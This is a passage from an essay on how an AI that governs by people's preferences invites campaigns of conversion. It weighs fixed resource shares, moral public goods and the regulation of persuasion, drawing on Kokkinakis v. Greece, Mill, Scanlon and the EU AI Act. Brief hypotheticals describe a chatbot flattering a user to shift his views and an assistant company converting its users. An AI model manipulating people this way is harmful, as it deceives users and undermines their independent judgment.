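If nobody may interfere with a person's share, they can do terrible things with it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky worries that a mostly selfish humanity might let anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The voters would lose nothing by this, and the victims wouldn't yet exist to object. Kosoy's private utopias would ban simulating existing people without their consent, but would let someone create low-status people to lord it over. Kosoy agrees that this could be bad but still greatly prefers it to human extinction.

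The obvious answer is to prohibit a few things everywhere. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, includes universal rights. A supplement to it says that even an advanced superintelligence might have to think hard about exactly where to draw the lines around torture and slavery. Enforcing this would also require monitoring every share, however distant, and the subtitle of Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* calls for "superintelligent surveillance".

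Whoever defines abuse gains some control over everyone's share. If a majority could add Sabbath-breaking to the list of abuses, A's supporters would again need only 21 converts to get their way everywhere. A list that no majority could extend would prevent this, but it would also permit any cruelty its writers failed to imagine.

### Goods that nobody pays for alone

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a different weakness, involving moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Like campaigns, these goods have a free-rider problem.

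In Forethought's example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally. Once they have basic comforts, each person values a dollar spent on a private project, such as simulations of themselves, 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on a good that everyone values. Acting separately, they spend nothing on the shared good. If they could all commit to contribute, each dollar a person gave would come with a dollar from everyone else, for a total of $10 billion. They would then put $99 trillion into the shared good, and everyone would be better off by their own standards.

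With fixed shares, a group would still have to get its members to contribute after its campaign ended. When a supporter of A spends her share on A, each of the 480 supporters gains 0.1 units, for a total of 48. If she could get even one unit of private enjoyment from her share, she would do better to spend it on herself. A convert may do the same, and then converting her gains A nothing. The estimate of 48 units per convert therefore assumes that the group can get its members to spend their shares on A.

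Voluntary contracts might not solve the funding problem. A contract that requires everyone's signature fails if one person refuses. If only 90% of people need to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't contribute. Forethought adds that people who expected such a contract could change their own values so that they no longer cared about the good being funded. Nobody would then ask them to contribute, and their former selves would still get what they wanted. The organizers could discourage this by including everyone who had ever cared about the good in the contract, but they would need a record of people's past values.

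Forethought therefore prefers to spread power widely and keep a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. That restores some of the incentive to win a majority. Suppose the 1,000 people pay 20% of their resources in tax, and a majority decides whether A or B gets the money. With 21 converts, A's supporters would gain 9,600 units from the tax and about 800 from the converts' remaining shares. The campaign would be worthwhile if it used up to about 495 units per convert. Taxing only for goods that nearly everyone wants would greatly reduce the problem, though people would argue about which goods qualified.

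Joint funding isn't always desirable either. Forethought notes that people might pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively. Coordination also won't increase total spending on shared goods if people always spend the same fraction of their resources on them, whatever those goods cost.

### Signing a share away

If people can sell their shares, they may end up without them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticizes *AI 2040* for letting people trade their claims on distant space, which could leave the rich owning other people's galaxies. When Russia privatized state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary people received shares but mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. The post proposes banning sales, long leases and the use of shares as collateral. Trammell and Ho give two reasons that could support such limits: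 people may plan badly for a future unlike anything they know, and concentrated ownership can give the owners political power over everyone else.

Religious and political groups would benefit even more from permanent gifts. Suppose a church can convert people for 10 units each, but only about a seventh of the effect lasts, as in the longest follow-up of AI persuasion. If people can take back control of their shares, each lasting convert takes about 68 units, more than the 48 that A's supporters gain. If new converts can give away their shares permanently, the church needs only 10 units per convert, because those who later leave can't recover what they gave. Letting people direct their shares but never give them away would therefore remove much of the reward for converting people only briefly.

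Even a temporary right to lend a share can expose people to pressure. *Splitting the Sun Equally* warns that solar power companies might hire only people who had rented them their sunlight at a discount. A church that controlled housing or jobs could set similar conditions.

### A choice that nobody could undo

Yudkowsky considered giving each person their own wish and decided that this might be a good eventual outcome but was a bad starting point. He called it a one-way hatch. Humanity's collective wishes could choose a system of separate shares, but if the AI began with that system, nobody would have the authority to change the rules for dividing the shares or for how their owners may affect one another. The programmers would have to get those rules right "on the very first try".

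This is a good reason for caution, especially about who counts as a person and what counts as harm. But if the system starts from collective wishes, whichever group wins the campaign to shape those wishes can change any part of it, including whether anyone gets a share. A fixed share protects people from future majorities because those majorities can't revise it.

The AI could assign only part of the resources at first. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, *AI 2040* mentions distributing 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Between distributions, people could correct mistakes in the rules, but each new distribution would give groups another reason to seek converts.

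## Restricting propaganda, and freedom of speech and conscience

The remedies so far change how an AI uses people's preferences, and nearly all of them leave people some reason to try to change each other's preferences. A society could instead regulate persuasion, as countries already regulate election campaigns and advertising, and a few regulate missionaries.

### Whether manipulation is like tampering with votes

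The argument for regulation is that manipulation is like electoral fraud. If an AI follows the majority, deceiving 21 people can change its policy as surely as forging their ballots would change an election. Freedom of speech doesn't protect forgery, and if the AI's authority comes from people's preferences, a society should be able to protect those preferences from interference too.

Forging a ballot and deceiving a voter can have the same effect, but they are different wrongs. A forger bypasses the voter's judgment, while a dishonest campaigner has to persuade the voter, who can check his claims or ignore him. An official can also identify a forged ballot without a view about who should win. To identify a lie about crime and the Sabbath, she needs to know the facts about crime. To decide whether a sermon about hell is manipulative, she may need a view on whether hell exists, because if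 it does, the sermon is a useful warning.

The argument against regulation is that whoever decides which influence is improper has a large say in which preferences people form, which is the power the rule was meant to keep anyone from having. A's supporters wouldn't need converts if they could have B's best arguments classed as manipulation. If the AI let the majority write the definition, 501 people could silence the other 499, and the AI could enforce their decision more thoroughly than any human censor.

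But some rules give officials much less of this power than others. A ban on paying people to convert requires almost no judgment about beliefs, while a ban on "harmful propaganda" requires a great deal. Leaving persuasion unregulated also gives power to others, such as a company whose chatbot millions of people consult. The argument is therefore strong against rules that require officials to judge content, but much weaker against other rules.

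### Mill and Scanlon on persuasion

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong about it. He added that even a true belief becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody may challenge it. Both points favor letting A's supporters campaign, since the majority that prefers B may be mistaken.

Mill allowed an exception to free speech when there is no time for a reply. In his example, someone may publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish him for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. If an AI acted on every new majority within minutes, any large audience would be a little like that mob. The designers could reduce this danger without censorship by making the AI wait before it changed a policy.

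The philosopher T. M. Scanlon based a stricter principle on autonomy in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He argued that autonomous people must be able to see themselves as the judges of what to believe and do. A government therefore can't restrict speech merely because listeners may come to believe something false, or may do harm because the speaker convinced them it was worth doing. It can usually punish the harmful act instead.

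Under a preference-following AI, a convert who wants the shops closed may not have to do anything to close them, because the AI counts the wish. That seems to be a reason to intervene earlier, while people are still being persuaded. But the AI still has to act on the wish, and its designers can prohibit it from persecuting anyone, whatever the majority wants. This would prevent the worst harms without restricting speech.

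Scanlon later found his principle too rigid. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he weighed the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders. Audiences have an interest in good conditions for making up their minds, and this interest can justify rules against deceptive advertising. He remained wary of letting governments regulate political speech, because governments are partisan.

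### A visit from Jehovah's Witnesses

The best-known attempt to separate proper from improper persuasion is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). The case concerned a Greek law from the 1930s Metaxas dictatorship that made proselytism a crime. The law covered attempts to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by exploiting the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

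In March 1986, Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki in Crete and talked to her about religion for about 15 minutes. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, told the police, and a court convicted the couple. An appeal court acquitted Kokkinakis's wife and reduced his sentence to three months, which he could convert into a fine. The appeal court held that he had analyzed Scripture so skillfully that Kyriakaki couldn't challenge him. She testified that the conversation hadn't influenced her beliefs.

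The European Court ruled for Kokkinakis by six votes to three. It held that religious freedom includes the right to try to convince one's neighbor, since otherwise the freedom to change religion could become "a dead letter". But it distinguished bearing witness from "improper proselytism", which a state could punish. Improper proselytism might involve offering material advantages, putting pressure on people in distress, or brainwashing. Greece lost because its courts had repeated the words of the law without showing what Kokkinakis had done that was improper. The Court left the law in place and declined to define improper proselytism.

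Judge Valticos dissented because he thought freedom of religion protected people's own faith but gave nobody a right to persistently try to change someone else's. He saw Kokkinakis as an expert in conversion and Kyriakaki as his ideal victim. Judges Foighel and Loizou also dissented, arguing that teaching a religion requires openness. They thought the visitors had entered the house on a false pretext and taken advantage of a woman with no theological training.

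Judge Martens agreed that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's religious freedom, but he went further than the majority. He argued that a state that must be neutral between religions has no standard for calling one way of spreading them improper, and cannot value the freedom to be left alone above the freedom to proselytize. He would have relied instead on ordinary laws, such as those against assault. Judge Pettiti, also in the majority, feared that an authoritarian government could abuse the power to decide whose mind was too weak to resist persuasion.

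The Greek experience supports them. Until 1975, the constitution banned proselytism only against the dominant religion. The 1975 constitution extended the ban to cover every known faith, but the government's representative couldn't give the Court an example of it protecting any other faith. Valticos thought this unsurprising in a country where nearly everyone was Orthodox, but the neutral rule had still protected the majority in practice. Greek courts had convicted people for promising refugees housing if they converted, which resembles bribery, but also for giving free booklets to "illiterate peasants".

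In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights let Greece punish air force officers for trying to convert airmen under their command, but not for trying to convert civilians. A rule based on rank is more workable than one based on naivety, because a court can establish rank far more easily.

Greece continued to prosecute people for proselytism. Bauer's *The Offence of "Proselytising" in Greece Before the ECHR* describes a farmer whom a court convicted in 2009 after he told a friend about his faith. The friend testified that he himself had asked to be baptised. The European Court dropped the farmer's case in 2022 because he had stopped replying to its letters. Bauer wrote the account for a Christian advocacy group that intervened in the case. In January 2023, a Greek court acquitted two more Jehovah's Witnesses of proselytism, according to the US State Department's *2023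 Report on International Religious Freedom*.

In June 2026, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against the Bulgarian town of Shumen, which had banned "religious propaganda" at people's homes. Introvigne's *ECHR Upholds Jehovah's Witnesses' Right to Preach Door to Door* explains that the town hadn't defined the phrase. Bulgaria claimed that it covered only abusive proselytism, but the judges found nothing in the text to separate abuse from ordinary preaching. The Court accepted that protecting residents' privacy was a legitimate aim, but held that mere exposure to religious ideas one doesn't share can't justify a general ban on peaceful missionary work (translation in Religion Clause, *European Court of Human Rights Rules in Favor of Jehovah's Witnesses*, 2026).

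### International and American law

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects the freedom to adopt a religion and to teach it, and forbids coercion that would impair a person's choice of belief. Article 20 requires states to outlaw propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

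Both articles would allow a campaign to close shops on the Sabbath, but a campaign to make 51% of a society hate the other 49% might violate Article 20. The article therefore covers advocacy of some of the preferences that would be most dangerous for an AI to follow. However, someone has to decide when advocacy becomes incitement, and governments can use such laws against their critics. When the United States ratified the treaty in 1992, it refused to let Article 20 restrict speech that its own Constitution protects.

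Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments can punish people for advocating illegal acts only if the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Campaigns to influence an AI ruler would rarely meet this test. If the AI persecuted a minority on the majority's behalf, the persecution might be legal and might come years after the speech.

United States law also protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, although fraud and perjury remain crimes. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-altered election material. The plaintiffs included a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris.

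### Europe's rules on AI manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

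The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the Act's prohibitions. They exempt lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and may appeal to emotion. Manipulation can be prohibited even if nobody intended it, since an AI can learn manipulative techniques in training.

Suppose Sam's chatbot flatters him whenever he speaks well of the Sabbath. The flattery might well qualify as manipulative, but the harm is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists physical, psychological and financial harm, and notes that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. Sam is content and has lost no money. A regulator could point to the harm that closing shops on the Sabbath would do to shopkeepers, but would then be judging the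 policy Sam now supports. The significant-harm threshold, meant to keep the ban narrow, could therefore draw regulators into the political dispute.

Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, kept the ban on manipulation and added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that providers' duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI still applied from August 2.

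### How platforms responded to the advertising rules

A separate EU regulation on political advertising became fully applicable on October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Political ads must carry labels, and the public must be able to find out who paid for them, how much they cost and whether they targeted particular people. The regulation also limits the use of personal data for targeting, but it doesn't require officials to decide whether an ad is true.

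The largest platforms chose to stop carrying the ads. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the company's ban to "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. The ban took effect on October 6, 2025, and covers ads about social issues as well as elections, though people can still post about politics.

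According to Pulse-Z, the withdrawals removed about €87 million in annual spending, judging by the 2024 European elections, and much of the activity moved to ordinary posts and paid influencers. Civil society groups could also no longer use these ads to raise money. A rule meant to make political advertising visible therefore made some of it harder to track and gave an advantage to anyone who already had a large following. In a society with an AI ruler, an established church could still reach its members for free, while a new group opposed to Sabbath closing would have lost a way to find supporters.

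### Comparing the tools

Bans work best against methods such as bribes and threats, which officials can identify without judging anyone's opinion. The penalties would have to be very large to deter a campaign that could decide policy. In the 1,000-person society, A's supporters would gain 48,000 units by spending 1,050. If regulators caught one such campaign in ten, the fine would have to exceed 469,500 units. Europe's €35 million fine would roughly double the cost of the cheapest campaign, since overturning a 51–49 majority among 130 million adults might cost about that much on the most optimistic estimate for chatbots. A fine also wouldn't change the converts back, so A would still win unless the AI discounted their new preferences.

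Disclosure requires less judgment about content, but it may do little to stop persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI and found that labeling the messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The Americans who chatted with an AI about Harris and Trump also knew it would try to persuade them. Even if disclosure halved the effect, A's campaign would take only 2,100 units. Disclosure can also expose unpopular groups to retaliation. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organization to hand over its membership list.

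Spending caps apply regardless of content, and they can stop an arms race. In the Tullock contest between A and B, each side would spend about 12,500 units and win half the time. If each could spend only 1,000, their odds would stay the same and together they would save 23,000 units. But the cap would increase the reward for cheating. With both sides at the cap, one more unit spent secretly would bring an expected gain of 12.5 units, compared with one unit without a cap. Caps also favor groups with many volunteers, and a government could set them low enough to protect itself from challengers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending but upheld limits on contributions.

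Funding replies adds speech instead of restricting it. Suppose the government gave B's supporters one unit for every unit A's supporters spent, and both sides were equally persuasive. In the Tullock model, A's chance of winning would stay at one half however much it spent, so it would have no reason to spend more than a token amount. In practice, the government would have to decide who spoke for the other side. Shop workers, atheists and people who keep a different Sabbath might all object to A's campaign for different reasons. A group could also secretly pay for a feeble campaign against itself to collect money for its reply. The US Supreme Court struck down a similar scheme in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), holding that it burdened the speech of candidates whose spending triggered payments to their opponents.

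A personal AI assistant could warn its user about a faked study or a flattering chatbot while letting her make up her own mind. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had accepted by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But an assistant that persuasive can also talk people into new beliefs. If 300 of B's 520 supporters used the same company's assistant, the company could give A a majority by converting 7% of them. A church could also give its members an assistant that called every outside argument a trick. Letting people choose among many competing assistants would reduce the company's influence but not the church's.

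| Tool | How much it depends on judging content | Who could abuse it | Does it lower the return on conversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on bribes and threats | Little | Selective prosecutors | Somewhat, by making converts cost more |
| Ban on manipulation | A great deal | Whoever defines manipulation | Only if detection is good and penalties are very large |
| Disclosure | Little, beyond deciding what is political | Governments or rivals that want to identify opponents | Probably not much |
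| Spending caps | Little | Incumbents and groups with a large following | They limit total spending but make extra spending more rewarding |
| Funding for replies | Some, in choosing who replies | Officials and sham opponents | Potentially a lot, if the replies are equally persuasive |
| Personal AI assistants | A great deal, but each user can choose | Companies and closed communities | Yes, if the assistants are independent and competent |

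Funded replies and independent assistants look better than bans on manipulation, because people remain free to keep listening even if an assistant's warning is mistaken or a reply is weak. None of these tools makes winning less valuable, so if an AI gave the winners control of everything for decades, groups would keep trying to get around them.

### When a faith requires conversion

Some believers would keep seeking converts even if converts brought them no political power. Bauer cites Jesus's command to "make disciples of all the nations", and the European Court called door-to-door preaching an essential part of the Jehovah's Witnesses' faith. Suppose a missionary gains 60 units from saving a person and loses 50 from the work of converting them. She will continue even if the AI ignores every convert. Punishment may not stop such believers either. Greek police arrested Kokkinakis more than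 60 times for proselytism after he joined the Witnesses in 1936, and he was still preaching door to door 50 years later.

A general ban on seeking converts would be a much heavier burden on a believer whose church teaches that she must recruit than on a member of a faith that doesn't recruit. But exempting her would be unfair to groups such as a tenants' union, which would have to stop campaigning while her church continued. It would also reward movements for teaching that recruitment is a sacred duty.

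A better compromise would let her preach freely while limiting what her converts could make the AI do to other people. A convert could keep the Sabbath, but the AI wouldn't close other people's shops because the convert wanted everyone to keep it. This would suit the Jehovah's Witnesses fairly well, since they generally stay out of politics and don't vote. Without this limit, an AI that read people's preferences directly would give their converts political influence they had never sought.

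A church that believes the whole society must keep the Sabbath would object that the AI was ignoring part of its creed. That is true, but the right to try to convince one's neighbor doesn't include a right to have an AI make the neighbor comply. This limit would also have held back abolitionists, as would a freeze on external preferences, and that objection is harder to answer. The designers would therefore have to protect potential victims through rights that didn't depend on how many people wanted them.
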